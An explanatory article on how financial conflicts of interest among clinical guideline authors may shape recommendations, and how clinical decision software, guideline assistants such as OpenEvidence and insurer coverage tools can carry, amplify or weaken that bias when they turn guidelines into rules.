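# Whose interests clinical decision AI serves when it applies practice guidelines

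## What does it mean for software to implement a clinical guideline?

A clinical practice guideline recommends how to prevent, diagnose or treat a condition. Medical societies write most guidelines, and public bodies write many of the rest. Clinicians rely on them because nobody can read every trial in a field. For decades, guidelines affected patients mainly through clinicians who had read them. Now health-record systems turn some recommendations into alerts and ready-made orders, and AI assistants draw on guidelines to answer doctors' questions. Insurers also build guidelines into the software that helps decide what to pay for.

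Many of the people and societies that write guidelines have financial ties to drug and device makers, and the companies that build the software have commercial interests too. Whether these ties and interests affect a patient's care depends on how guideline writers arrive at a recommendation and what the software does with it.

### Who writes guidelines, and how

In 1990 the Institute of Medicine, the health arm of the US National Academies, defined guidelines as "systematically developed statements" that help practitioners and patients decide on appropriate care in specific circumstances. The institute's 2009 book chapter *Conflicts of Interest and Development of Clinical Practice Guidelines* lays out the usual steps in developing them.

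A sponsor, such as a medical society or a government agency, picks the guideline's topic and arranges the funding. It appoints a guideline panel, the group that weighs the evidence and agrees or votes on the recommendations. The panel decides which clinical questions to answer and which outcomes matter. Then the panel or a contractor carries out a systematic review, searching for all the relevant studies and using explicit rules to select and appraise them. The review often includes a meta-analysis, which pools the trial results into one estimate. The panel drafts recommendations and links each one to its evidence. Reviewers inside and outside the sponsoring body comment, the panel revises, and the sponsor or a journal publishes the result. The sponsor then watches for new research that would call for an update.

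The evidence alone seldom settles the matter. Trials often leave out children, older adults and people with several illnesses, and for many questions good trials do not exist. The 2009 chapter calls this shortage of usable research arguably the biggest problem in guideline writing. Panels fill the gaps with clinical experience, so it matters a good deal who sits on them.

Specialty societies write more guidelines than anyone else. In March 2009 the National Guideline Clearinghouse, a US government database that closed in 2018, held 2,343 guidelines. Specialty societies had sponsored 959, other professional associations 408, government agencies outside the US 214, US agencies 165 and for-profit organisations 21 (some guidelines had several sponsors and are counted more than once). Congress created an agency in 1989 to promote guidelines, but nearly cut off its funds in 1995 after back surgeons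 lobbied against its advice on low back pain. The agency survived, but it stopped writing guidelines and instead funded systematic reviews that others could use. In 2008 a review of a complex topic could cost $300,000 or more, which helps to explain why industry money appeals to a society that wants to write a guideline.

### Rating the evidence and rating the advice

Many guideline bodies use a rating system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluations), whose central idea is to keep two judgements separate.

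One judgement concerns the quality, or certainty, of the evidence: how sure the panel can be that a treatment's true effect lies close to the estimate from the studies. The panel rates the evidence high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. The panel lowers the rating if the studies had flaws in their conduct, disagreed with one another, left a wide margin of error, or dealt with different patients or outcomes from the ones in question. It also lowers the rating if unfavourable results seem to have gone unpublished. It can raise the rating of observational evidence, for instance when the effect is very large.

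The other judgement is the strength of the recommendation, meaning how firmly clinicians should follow it. A strong recommendation means the panel believes nearly every informed patient in that situation would want the treatment. A conditional recommendation (some panels write "weak") means the right choice depends on the patient's values, the cost or the setting. A panel can have good evidence that a drug works and still not recommend it strongly, because the benefit may be too small to justify the price or side effects. Occasionally a panel makes a strong recommendation on poor evidence, typically for a life-threatening illness with no alternative.

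The World Health Organization (WHO, 2025) applied the system in its first guideline on GLP-1 drugs for obesity, the class that includes semaglutide. WHO's member states had asked for the guideline, and WHO drew its panel from researchers, clinicians, ethicists and people living with obesity. The main recommendation is that adults, except pregnant women, may use the drugs as a long-term treatment. The evidence behind it is of moderate certainty, according to Close Concerns' *WHO issues new global guidelines on GLP-1 RA use for adults*. WHO accepted that the drugs work but made the recommendation conditional because data on long-term safety and on stopping the drugs were limited, current costs were a concern, health systems were not ready, and unequal access could widen existing gaps.

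A companion recommendation that doctors may offer patients on these drugs an intensive diet and exercise programme is also conditional, but in this case because the evidence itself is of low certainty. A program that stored only "GLP-1 drugs recommended for a body mass index of 30 or more" would lose both the rating and the reasons for it.

### What counts as a conflict of interest

A financial conflict of interest is a payment, investment or other financial tie that could sway a person's judgement on the matter at hand, such as consulting fees paid to a panel member by the maker of a drug under review. An organisational conflict of interest is the same kind of tie held by an organisation, such as a medical society or a software company. The National Academies committee gave the example of a society that needs company money. Without distorting any evidence, the society may propose topics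 that companies will pay for, such as how to use a product, and never ask whether doctors should use it at all.

Intellectual conflicts need not involve money. A panellist may have defended a position in print for twenty years, or may practise the specialty whose procedure is under review. The specialist's income is often at stake as well, so the conflict can be both intellectual and financial.

A conflict of interest is a situation that creates a risk of bias, but it does not prove that a person is biased. A panellist may weigh the trials fairly despite receiving industry fees, or badly without receiving any. People with industry ties often have the expertise a panel needs, which is the main argument for letting them take part. Whether such ties change recommendations is an empirical question.

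### From document to program

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient. Its most common form is an alert in the health record. US cholesterol guidelines, for example, advise a statin for most adults aged 40 to 75 with diabetes. A hospital can turn that into a rule that shows a message when the doctor opens the chart of a patient who is in that age range, has diabetes on the problem list and has no statin on the medication list. The message may include a button that opens an order with a drug and dose already filled in. An order set covers a whole condition by putting the tests and drugs for, say, a patient admitted with pneumonia on a single screen, with some of the boxes already ticked. Someone at the hospital or the vendor chose every criterion in the rule and every default on the screen.

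Writing such rules takes a lot of work, because guidelines are prose for people to read. *CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn guidelines on headache, low back pain and referral for suspected prostate cancer into trees of yes-or-no questions. A sudden "thunderclap" headache, for instance, leads straight to the emergency department, while a diagnosis of migraine requires at least two of three features. When the researchers checked the trees by hand, they found that the model had sometimes miscounted how many criteria a patient had to meet, and that it was less precise about time limits, such as symptoms lasting more than a set number of weeks.

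Next, a language model worked through the trees for 323 invented patients. It caught every patient who needed a referral, but this is limited evidence of accuracy because 288 of the 323 needed one, and a program that referred everybody would have done the same. The system was less successful at choosing the correct pathway. Its F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms and equal 1 when there are none, were 0.47 for headache, 0.72 for back pain and 0.77 for prostate cancer.

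The model was GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. Even with better models, someone has to make the choices that a guideline may leave open, such as what counts as "severe" pain, what to do when a test result is missing, or whether a conditional recommendation justifies interrupting a doctor. The software has to do something in each of these cases, so whoever builds it has to complete the guideline as part of implementing it.

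Much of this is hidden in a guideline assistant, a tool built on a language model that answers clinical questions from guidelines and medical literature. The most prominent in the United States is OpenEvidence, whose company Daniel Nadler founded in 2022. According to Martyniuk and McNeil's *OpenEvidence* (2026), a clinician types a question in ordinary language, with details of the case if they wish, and gets back an answer with references. Such assistants typically search a document collection and pass chosen passages to the language model, a step called retrieval. Nobody writes a rule for each type of patient. The answer depends on which documents are in the collection, which passages the search selects, and how the model combines them.

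Guideline writers now supply some of those documents directly. In May 2026, OpenEvidence and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists announced that the tool would include the College's clinical guidance (OpenEvidence, 2026). Two months later, the company added EvidenceGrade, a feature that applies GRADE to the medical literature in real time (Pennic, 2026). Rating the quality of evidence is only part of what a guideline panel does with GRADE. The panel also has to debate costs, patients' values and feasibility to decide how strong a recommendation should be.

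A hospital decides which alerts run in its records system, but doctors can sign up for an assistant themselves. Stanford Medicine (2026) took the rise of OpenEvidence as a sign that doctors often bypass the IT departments that used to control which software entered the clinic.

Insurers' coverage tools use guidelines to decide whether a health plan will pay. Many US insurers license commercial sets of criteria, and InterQual is one of the best known. Suppose a doctor requests semaglutide for a patient with obesity. The tool compares the patient's record with the plan's criteria, perhaps a body mass index of 30 or more and a documented attempt at diet and exercise, and then approves the request or passes it to a human reviewer. A conditional recommendation gives the insurer wide discretion. WHO says adults "may" use such drugs and lists cost among its reservations, so a plan that pays and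 a plan that refuses could both cite it.

### How widely clinicians use guideline assistants

*Clinician Use of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Clinical Information Platform* (Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues, JAMA, 15 October 2026) has the best usage figures. It covers 952,008 verified US clinicians, 556,200 of them physicians. From January 2024 to June 2026, they put roughly 271 million questions to OpenEvidence. The number of clinicians using the tool in a given month grew from 355 at the start to 703,265 at the end, according to Azra Bihorac in Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). About 90% of users came back from one month to the next, according to the Swiss physician Jeannot in *OpenEvidence* (2026). In Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, Jena contrasted this uptake with that of electronic health records,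 which he said spread slowly and only after government regulation.

Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence. The study's publisher, the JAMA Network, licenses its content to the platform, including the full text of 13 journals, under a multi-year deal from 2025, as Fierce Healthcare's *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine* reported. Kirsten Bibbins-Domingo, JAMA's editor-in-chief, publicly welcomed the deal and later co-wrote the editorial that accompanied the study. In the terms set out above, the three employees have a financial conflict of interest and the publisher has an organisational one.

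On the other hand, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital led the study, and it had federal funding. The editorial was hardly promotional, since it warned that a citation in an answer does not show that the tool read the source correctly or that the source fits the patient. Only the company could have supplied the totals of users and questions, and these leave little room for interpretation. There is more room for interpretation in how the questions were sorted by topic, which the researchers did with a language model.

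Surveys that do not depend on the company's data show a similar pattern. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) drew on responses from 1,692 physicians in January and February. Over 80% used AI professionally, and nearly 40% used it to summarize research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points since 2024. The association publishes JAMA, so its survey is not a fully independent check. Bagla et al. (2026) surveyed hospital doctors and found that they used AI mainly to supplement their decision-making and preferred a platform made for medicine.

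Physicians ask OpenEvidence more about treatment and management (33.1% of questions) than about diagnosis (13.9%). Many questions also fall outside the asker's specialty, from 35% in the lowest specialty to 88% in emergency medicine, and doctors are less likely to notice a bad answer outside their own field. Jeannot points out that most published evaluations of these tools test diagnosis and exam-style questions, so their reliability on choosing a treatment or dose is largely unknown. The study does not fill that gap, since it measured neither the accuracy of the answers nor what happened to patients. Drug makers also have the most to gain from one answer over another when the question is about treatment.

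## Do industry ties change what guidelines recommend?

Financial ties between guideline writers and industry are common and well documented. Guidelines written by people with such ties seem somewhat more likely to favour the drug or device in question, but the evidence for this is weaker, and it is harder still to show that the money is the cause.

### How common the ties are

*Prevalence of financial conflicts of interest among panel members* (Neuman, Korenstein and colleagues, 2011) examined 14 guidelines on diabetes and high cholesterol that national bodies in the United States and Canada issued between 2000 and 2010. It counted panellists as having a tie if they owned shares in a maker of drugs for the condition or had received direct payments from one, such as a research grant or speaking fees. Of 288 panel members, 150 (52%) had a tie. Of the 138 who declared one, 128 had received personal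 payments or held shares, not just research funding. Twelve panels named a chair, and six of those chairs had ties.

Ties were much rarer on government panels (16% of members) than on other panels (69%). Part of that gap probably arose because four of the six government guidelines published no declarations of interest, so Neuman and colleagues could find ties on those panels only by searching members' publications and the web. Among guidelines that did publish declarations, the gap narrowed to 46% against 72%. The 46% comes from only two panels. Three of the 15 members of a Canadian task force had ties, but so did eight of the nine members of a US government panel on cholesterol, so government sponsorship evidently does not guarantee a panel without industry ties.

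Newer counts use payment records that companies now have to publish or have agreed to publish. *Disclosed and Undisclosed Conflicts of Interest in US Guidelines* (Bianconi, Fiore and colleagues, presented at a 2025 congress on peer review) covers five US obesity guidelines issued since 2016. Companies active in obesity had paid 80 of the 145 authors (55%) before publication. *Financial conflicts of interest among authors of clinical practice guidelines in Spain* (Martín-Benlloch, Morales-Garzón and colleagues, 2026) reports payments to 564 of 704 authors (80%) across 60 guidelines, worth about €13 million in total. The Spanish figure is not directly comparable with the others because it includes conference fees and travel, covers large drug companies whether or not they sold a drug for the condition, and counts some payments made after the guideline came out.

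Many authors in both countries had not declared the payments. Neither team compared the recommendations of authors who took money with those of authors who did not.

Companies also fund organisations that produce guidelines. Campsall, Colizza and colleagues (2016), in *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines*, found that 63% of 95 such organisations reported industry funding, and that organisations with stronger conflict-of-interest policies made fewer positive recommendations about patented products.

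### Comparing recommendations

The main attempt to measure how industry ties affect recommendations is a systematic review published in both the BMJ and the Cochrane Library, *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020). It found 21 studies of documents that recommend drugs or devices. Besides guidelines, these documents were advisory committee reports (mostly from committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on approving products), opinion pieces such as editorials, and narrative reviews, which summarise a field without a systematic search.

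The studies typically sorted documents by whether the authors or funders had industry ties, then counted how often each group favoured the product. The reviewers calculated a relative risk by dividing the share of favourable documents in the group with ties by the share in the group without. A value of 1 means no difference, and 1.26 means favourable recommendations were 26% more common where there were ties. The 95% confidence interval gives the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

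| Document | Studies pooled | Documents | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 4 | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 4 | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 4 | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 4 | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four types together | 13 | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

For guidelines alone, the interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with ties making no difference and also with a large effect. The reviewers estimated that a reader would find one more favourable recommendation in about nine guidelines with ties than in nine without. That implies that roughly 42 in 100 guidelines without ties were favourable, compared with 53 in 100 with them, though the interval allows the second number to be anything from 39 to 71. The review therefore proves neither that ties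 are harmless nor that guidelines are biased. The 2023 guide *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites the same interval in calling the influence of conflicts uncertain, though it still urges readers to look for them.

The combined estimate is more precise, and its interval excludes 1. But the reviewers decided to pool the four document types only after seeing the data, and only 86 of the 1,456 documents were guidelines. The combined estimate applies to guidelines only if industry ties affect them in much the same way as they affect editorials. That may not be true, because guideline panels increasingly follow standard methods, while editorial writers have more freedom.

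Across 17,816 votes on FDA advisory committees, members with industry ties were 1.14 times as likely as other members to vote for approval (1.07 to 1.21). A more recent review of 18 studies, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, found mixed evidence of a link between ties and members' votes. The link was much clearer among members of the public who spoke at the meetings, where speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony.

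Nejstgaard and colleagues judged that 15 of the 21 underlying studies had not dealt properly with confounding, which occurs when documents differ in ways other than their authors' ties that could also affect their recommendations. Some studies, for example, compared documents on different cancer drugs. If the experts writing about the better drugs were also better paid, ties would appear to produce favourable advice even if they had no influence.

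Two studies avoided some of this by each comparing one guideline with industry ties to one without. One pair concerned efalizumab, a psoriasis drug. In both studies, only the guideline with ties was favourable, but two pairs is a very small sample, and researchers may have picked them because the contrast was striking.

Another flaw is that eleven studies relied entirely on what authors had declared. Some authors in the "no ties" group must have had undeclared payments, which makes the two groups look more alike than they were and probably hides part of any effect. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low, depending on the type of document and the version of GRADE they applied. A modest effect on guidelines seems most likely.

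Industry money can also affect a guideline through the studies the panel reads, even when no panel member has industry ties. Earlier Cochrane reviews found that industry-funded studies, mainly trials, reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as others, and that systematic reviews with industry funding or authors with conflicts of interest did so 1.98 times as often as those without.

### Widening the definition of a disease

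A panel can enlarge a drug's market without recommending the drug, by changing who counts as ill. *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* (Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the latest publications in which expert panels had revised the definitions or diagnostic criteria for 14 common conditions in the United States. Of the 16 publications, ten widened the definition, one narrowed it, and five had an unclear effect.

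Some panels created a category of "pre-disease", as when the 2003 hypertension panel introduced "pre-hypertension" for people whose blood pressure had previously counted as normal. Others lowered a threshold, as when the depression panel removed a rule that had excluded bereaved people from the diagnosis. Others introduced more sensitive tests or earlier diagnosis, as for heart attacks and rheumatoid arthritis.

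Fourteen panels disclosed their members' interests, and on average 75% of members had industry ties. Members with ties typically had them to seven companies. Almost all the companies with the most ties to a panel sold or were developing a drug for the condition the panel was defining. Bristol-Myers Squibb, Merck and Novartis, which all sold blood pressure drugs, each had ties to 8 of the 11 members of the panel that created the diagnosis of pre-hypertension.

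Moynihan and colleagues say that their data do not show that ties led to wider definitions. They had no comparison group of panels without ties. One panel in their sample, on anaemia in kidney disease, narrowed the definition even though 15 of its 17 members had ties. Widening a definition can also be justified. The hypertension panel, for example, cited studies showing that people with blood pressure in the new category faced higher risks later.

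Whatever the cause, none of the 16 publications rigorously assessed the harm of labelling more people as ill, and fewer than half mentioned it. Industry ties on such panels seem to remain common. Of 92 US physicians who worked on the latest edition of the *DSM*, the American psychiatric manual, 55 (60%) had received company payments, according to *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, a 2026 overview.

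### The sepsis guidelines and Xigris

Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that can shut down the organs. In 2001 the FDA approved Xigris, Eli Lilly's drug for severe sepsis, based mainly on a single large trial. The agency's outside advisers had split evenly over it, the Sun Journal reported, and a course of treatment cost $6,800. Sales fell far short of analysts' expectations.

Robert Danner, a specialist at the US National Institutes of Health speaking in a private capacity, told KPBS (2006) that Lilly responded by hiring a public relations firm, which came up with the message that the drug's price was forcing doctors to ration it. Lilly funded a new task force on the ethics of rationing in intensive care, and the task force promoted that message. KPBS put the grant at $2 million, while Sheldon Rampton of PR Watch, which tracks the public relations industry, put it at $1.8 million.

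A group of physicians, many of them with financial ties to Lilly, founded the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, and Lilly supplied most of its funding. The campaign began by writing new treatment guidelines, which came out in 2004 and urged doctors to give Lilly's sepsis drug, Xigris, to patients at high risk of death. At least 11 medical groups endorsed the guidelines, but the Infectious Diseases Society of America did not.

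In October 2006 Danner and two colleagues, Peter Eichacker and Charles Natanson, attacked the guidelines in *Surviving sepsis*, an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They argued that the trials gave little support for using Xigris and accused Lilly of "marketing strategies masquerading as evidence-based medicine". They were especially worried about "bundles", sets of guideline recommendations that could become measures of a hospital's performance and perhaps a basis for payment.

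According to the trade magazine MMM, Lilly replied that its funding was proper and openly discussed, and that it had no role in the guidelines' content beyond providing money. A physician blogger objected in *The Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines* (2006) that the critics had relied entirely on Lilly's involvement. That was unfair, since they had also disputed the trial evidence. In October 2011 Lilly withdrew Xigris after a new trial found that it did not save lives in patients with septic shock.

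The drug's failure does not prove that money swayed the panel. Doctors with no ties could have read the 2001 trial the same way, and the FDA, which had no stake in sales, approved the drug. The critic Eichacker also had a public position to defend, because he had voted against approval as an FDA adviser. It is also unclear how much Lilly gained, since Xigris sales in the first half of 2006 were $98 million, 16% lower than a year earlier.

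Lilly's defence is incomplete because, even if nobody at the company touched the text, Lilly paid for the campaign that decided sepsis needed new guidelines and for the task force that told doctors they were under-using its drug. This is the kind of organisational conflict of interest that worried the National Academies committee. The funding affects which questions get asked, so a review of each panellist's personal finances would not reveal the conflict.

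### Cause or correlation?

Even if guidelines from panels with industry ties are more favourable, the money may not have changed any panel member's mind. Companies may hire experts who already like their drugs. A company that wants a speaker for its new diabetes drug has little reason to invite a doctor who thinks it is useless. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, an article criticising how that society wrote its advice, quotes a pharmaceutical marketing textbook that advises companies to identify influential doctors who can, among other things, "help draft treatment guidelines".

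To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know what each expert thought before the first payment, and guideline studies rarely record that. The best evidence that payments change behaviour comes from studies of prescribing. According to *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs*, a 2023 BMJ paper, doctors who receive payments from a drug company consistently prescribe more of its drugs, and several studies designed to isolate cause strongly suggest that the payments cause the increase.

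The prescribing research makes an effect on guideline panels more plausible, but the two settings differ. Much of that research concerns doctors choosing between near-equivalent drugs, where switching has little downside for the doctor. A panellist has to defend a recommendation to colleagues who have read the same trials.

Whether payments change experts' opinions or go to experts who already agree matters less to patients than to the experts' reputations. Suppose companies only pay for the research, travel and lectures of doctors who already favour their drugs. Those doctors become better known, and societies that look for prominent experts are more likely to put them on panels. The panel then leans towards the drug, although every member is sincere.

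Guidelines may also favour these drugs because they work better. Companies spend most on experts in fields where they have new products, and some new products are better than the old ones. A guideline on a disease with an effective new drug would then tend to have more paid authors and more favourable advice. To test this, researchers need to hold the drug and the evidence constant and vary only the ties.

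The panel for a Japanese guideline on gout and high uric acid came close to testing whether industry ties change recommendations. *Comparison of Recommendations Made by Committee Members with and without Financial Conflict* (Hisatome, Hamada and colleagues, 2023) describes how 26 members considered whether patients who also had kidney disease, high blood pressure or heart failure should receive drugs that lower uric acid. Eight members had received enough industry money to lose their vote, though they could join the discussion, so the other 18 decided the recommendations. The eight then voted on the same questions as an experiment.

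The two groups agreed each time. For kidney disease, 17 of the 18 members without ties and seven of the eight with ties conditionally recommended the drugs. For high blood pressure and heart failure, most members without ties and all eight with ties voted against treatment. The members with ties were, if anything, stricter. Half of them recommended firmly against the drugs in heart failure, compared with two of the 18 without ties.

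The study covers one small panel, and the eight knew that their votes would not count and that researchers would analyse them, which Hisatome and colleagues acknowledge may have made the eight stricter. The eight had also taken part in the discussion, so any influence they had on the other 18 would make the two groups' votes look more alike. The study's first and last authors report lecture fees or honoraria from drug companies. Still, the result counts against the simple claim that experts vote for whoever pays them.

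Non-financial interests could matter as much as financial ones. Nejstgaard and colleagues found only one study that tested this, covering 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Panels that included a radiologist were 2.10 times as likely to recommend routine screening, with an interval from 0.92 to 4.77. This estimate is larger than the one for financial ties in guidelines, but far less certain. Radiologists also earn money from screening, so the study cannot separate the effect of their beliefs from that of their income. Akl, Munn and Khabsa (January 2026) asked in *Management of Conflicts of Interest in Practice Guidelines* whether panels should also consider members' open-mindedness.

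Financial ties deserve separate attention because money mostly pushes one way, though some people see little point in singling it out when everyone on a panel has some commitment. Companies pay people who might favour their products, and hardly anyone pays experts to recommend an old generic drug or no treatment. Intellectual commitments vary more, so a panel can balance them, for example by including both a surgeon and a physiotherapist. It cannot offset a drug maker's consultant with one paid to favour no treatment.

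### The case for experts with ties

Defenders of industry-linked experts argue that the people who ran the trials know most about them, including the side effects and which patients were excluded. Companies want to work with leading specialists, so a rule against ties could shut out much of the available knowledge. Moynihan and colleagues accept that the high proportions of members with ties on the panels they studied may reflect how common ties are among specialists, and that senior specialists without ties may be harder to find. The Japanese votes are also consistent with this defence, since expertise may have made the members with ties more sceptical of the drugs.

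Some guideline panels already report no industry ties. *Conflicts of Interest among Authors of Clinical Practice Guidelines for Glycemic Control* compared diabetes guidelines and found that the share of authors with financial conflicts ranged from zero to 94%. The American Diabetes Association's guideline had the highest share, while the guideline from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence reported none, although both organizations needed people who understood diabetes drugs. The comparison relied on what authors disclosed, however, and it does not establish which guideline gave better advice.

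Experts with ties often say that the money does not affect their judgement. They may be right, but their assurance is weak evidence because people are poor judges of what influences them. Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* advises patients and doctors to rely mainly on guidelines by authors without financial conflicts and, where none exist, to read the others with caution. This advice is reasonable given the evidence, since readers who follow it lose little if ties turn out to be harmless. It is less useful when every guideline on a condition has conflicted authors, which the Spanish and US counts suggest will often be the case.

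A panel can also use an expert's knowledge without giving the expert a vote, as the Japanese panel did. An investigator who ran a trial can explain why patients dropped out, then leave the decision to others. But an expert who joins the discussion can still persuade those who vote.

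## How does a bias in a guideline carry over into software?

A panel's recommendation may slightly favour a drug because of members' industry ties or for some other reason. How many extra patients end up taking the drug depends on later choices by others, including hospital committees, software vendors, insurers and the engineers who build guideline assistants. They pick a guideline, turn its sentences into exact conditions, set cut-offs and decide what the order screen shows first. In a guideline assistant, they also design the search and influence how the answer is worded. Any of these choices can strengthen, weaken or reverse the original bias. Researchers have mostly studied the steps one at a time, so any estimate of the combined effect is an inference.

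### Choosing a guideline

Guidelines from different societies on the same condition often disagree. The hospital or its software vendor chooses among them for an alert, the insurer or the firm that sells the criteria chooses for a coverage tool, and the company that assembles the document collection chooses for a guideline assistant. This choice can bring the influence of a panel's industry ties into the software even if nobody at the hospital has such ties. The panels behind the diabetes guidelines described earlier differed widely in their industry ties.

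*Implementation of a software-based decision support tool for guideline-appropriate preoperative evaluation* (Kagerbauer, Wißler and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that combined three societies' guidelines on checking patients before surgery. The German guideline recommends a heart ultrasound only for new, unexplained breathlessness or worsening heart failure. The European Society of Cardiology recommends either a heart ultrasound or a blood test for every patient with heart failure facing medium- or high-risk surgery. Three experts settled such conflicts by consensus. A doctor who sees only the resulting rule cannot tell that the societies disagreed.

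The problem is much larger for patients with several illnesses. In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, Xie and Du (2026) studied 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs that also protect the heart and kidneys. They used a language model to turn each drug recommendation into a rule with a condition and an action, and an expert corrected the rules. They then used a logic solver, a program that checks whether statements can all be true together, to look for pairs of rules that could apply to the same patient at once but gave incompatible advice.

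It found 37 pairs of rules that contradicted each other about exactly the same patients. For people on dialysis, for example, one rule called for continuing the drug and another for stopping it. In 115 pairs, a rule for a subgroup clashed with a rule for the wider group. The other 2,442 pairs, about 94% of the total (the paper's abstract gives 90.6%), clashed only in patients who met two separate conditions. For instance, one rule recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor for diabetes with moderately reduced kidney function, and another rules it out for anyone with symptoms of low blood pressure.

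These numbers overstate how often doctors face a real dilemma. They count pairs of rules, not patients, so a single exception such as low blood pressure is counted as a clash with every rule that recommends the drug. Most doctors would let the warning override the recommendation and see no contradiction. Some of the clashes are also mild, such as that between a rule to "avoid" metformin below one level of kidney function and a rule that forbids it below a lower level.

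A program ranks one guideline above another only if somebody writes an order of priority into it. In the guidelines that Xie and Du studied, diabetes specialists worry most about a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, while heart specialists worry most about low blood pressure. Whoever sets the priorities decides which society's advice is followed for a patient with both diabetes and heart failure, and no guideline panel voted on that decision.

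### Turning words into conditions

Guidelines often tell doctors to "consider" a treatment, to offer it "if clinically appropriate", or to offer it to patients at "high risk". Vague phrases like these weaken guidelines even before software applies them. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* cites a study by Grol and colleagues in which Dutch general practitioners followed vague recommendations 35% of the time and clear ones 67% of the time.

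A computer rule needs to state exactly what to do and when. *The GuideLine Implementability Appraisal (GLIA)*, a checklist for guideline writers, ranks these two requirements highest because a recommendation that fails either will be used inconsistently. A software builder working from a vague recommendation often has no correct answer to look up. According to *Evidence-informed language*, a survey of medical students and specialists in German-speaking countries, guideline writers themselves seem to disagree on how often they expect readers to act on a given wording. An alert for "consider" could reasonably appear for every eligible patient or for none.

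CPGPrompt, the system that converts guidelines into decision trees, handled numbers much better than descriptions of symptoms. It starts with the most urgent conditions, at the top of the tree, and asks the language model one yes-or-no question at a time. It acts on the first branch whose conditions the patient meets. The prostate cancer guideline relies largely on blood test results, such as a level of 20 or more, and the system correctly handled all five invented patients who met none of the guideline's criteria.

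The headache guideline relies on patients' descriptions of their symptoms. Its test cases included 30 invented patients who needed no referral, and the precision of 0.82 that Deng and colleagues report implies that the system referred 21 or 22 of them. The system had particular difficulty with notes that said "no red flag symptoms" or "denies neurological deficits".

For referrals, this errs on the safe side, as Deng and colleagues argue, although it costs money and overcrowds clinics. The same tendency in a rule for starting a drug would lead to more prescriptions.

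Translation can also widen a rule by accident. Before the corrections, Xie and Du's expert compared 565 machine-written rules with the original text and found that 80.1% matched exactly. In 63 of the 111 faulty rules, the model had dropped context that the guideline gave elsewhere. A recommendation under the heading "Treatment for T2DM" (type 2 diabetes), for example, could become a rule that did not require the patient to have diabetes. In nine others, the model had changed the strength or direction of the advice, for instance by turning "should be considered" into "recommend".

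Some recommendations never become rules. *MedGuideX* (2026), which presents a method for training language models on guidelines, discards any recommendation that does not describe a concrete action or cannot be expressed as a condition and an action. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026), which covers the guidelines of Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, notes that omitted or badly translated rules could reveal which recommendations are vague.

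This filter may favour drugs, because "Start the drug if the body mass index is 30 or more" is easy to convert into software and "discuss what matters to the patient" is not. Zimmerman similarly argues in *Clinical Decision Support Systems* that designers may find drugs easier to build into a system than information about diet. If so, software could lean further towards prescribing than the guideline does, even if nobody paid for that result. This is a plausible inference, but none of these projects measured it.

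### Setting thresholds

Panels set many thresholds themselves, and software generally uses them unchanged. Ten of the 16 panels that Moynihan and colleagues studied widened the definition of a disease. When a panel does this, the software's rule applies to the additional patients as soon as someone updates it.

The builder still has some discretion because older and newer guidelines set different limits. Older guidelines on SGLT2 drugs often advised against them when the kidneys' filtration rate fell below 30. Newer ones lowered the limit to 20 or 25, or dropped it for some uses. A hospital that keeps the old limit excludes patients who might benefit, while one that adopts the new limit the day it appears relies entirely on the latest panel's judgement.

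The builder also has to specify how recent a test result must be and what happens when it is missing. If a record does not mention heart failure, the patient may not have it, or nobody may have checked. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines* gives this distinction as a reason to keep clinicians involved, since it affects which rules apply. If the program treats every gap as "no", it will miss some patients who need a drug and offer it to others who have an unrecorded reason to avoid it.

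A doctor who reads the guideline can treat a threshold as approximate. A patient barely over it, with mild disease and a dislike of tablets, may leave without a prescription. A simple software rule treats that patient the same as one far over the threshold.

### Losing strength, dissent and disclosures

Kagerbauer and colleagues tested what happens when doctors have to follow every recommendation, however weak. At a Munich university hospital, 204 high-risk patients awaiting planned surgery each had two assessments. The anaesthetist on duty did one in the usual way, and another anaesthetist did the other with the software, following all its recommendations. A guideline expert then reviewed both sets of results.

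The anaesthetist using the software cleared 18.1% of patients for surgery without further tests, compared with 74.0% under usual care and 47.5% for the expert. Judged against the expert, the software led to unnecessary tests for 31.4% of patients. Of the recommendations for further tests, 82.2% were weak.

The software displayed each recommendation's grade, but this made little difference because the study's rules required the anaesthetist to comply whatever the grade. A hospital could create the same problem by making doctors justify every alert they dismiss, or by scoring them on how often they comply. The study covers one hospital, and its standard is the judgement of a single expert who never saw the patients, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

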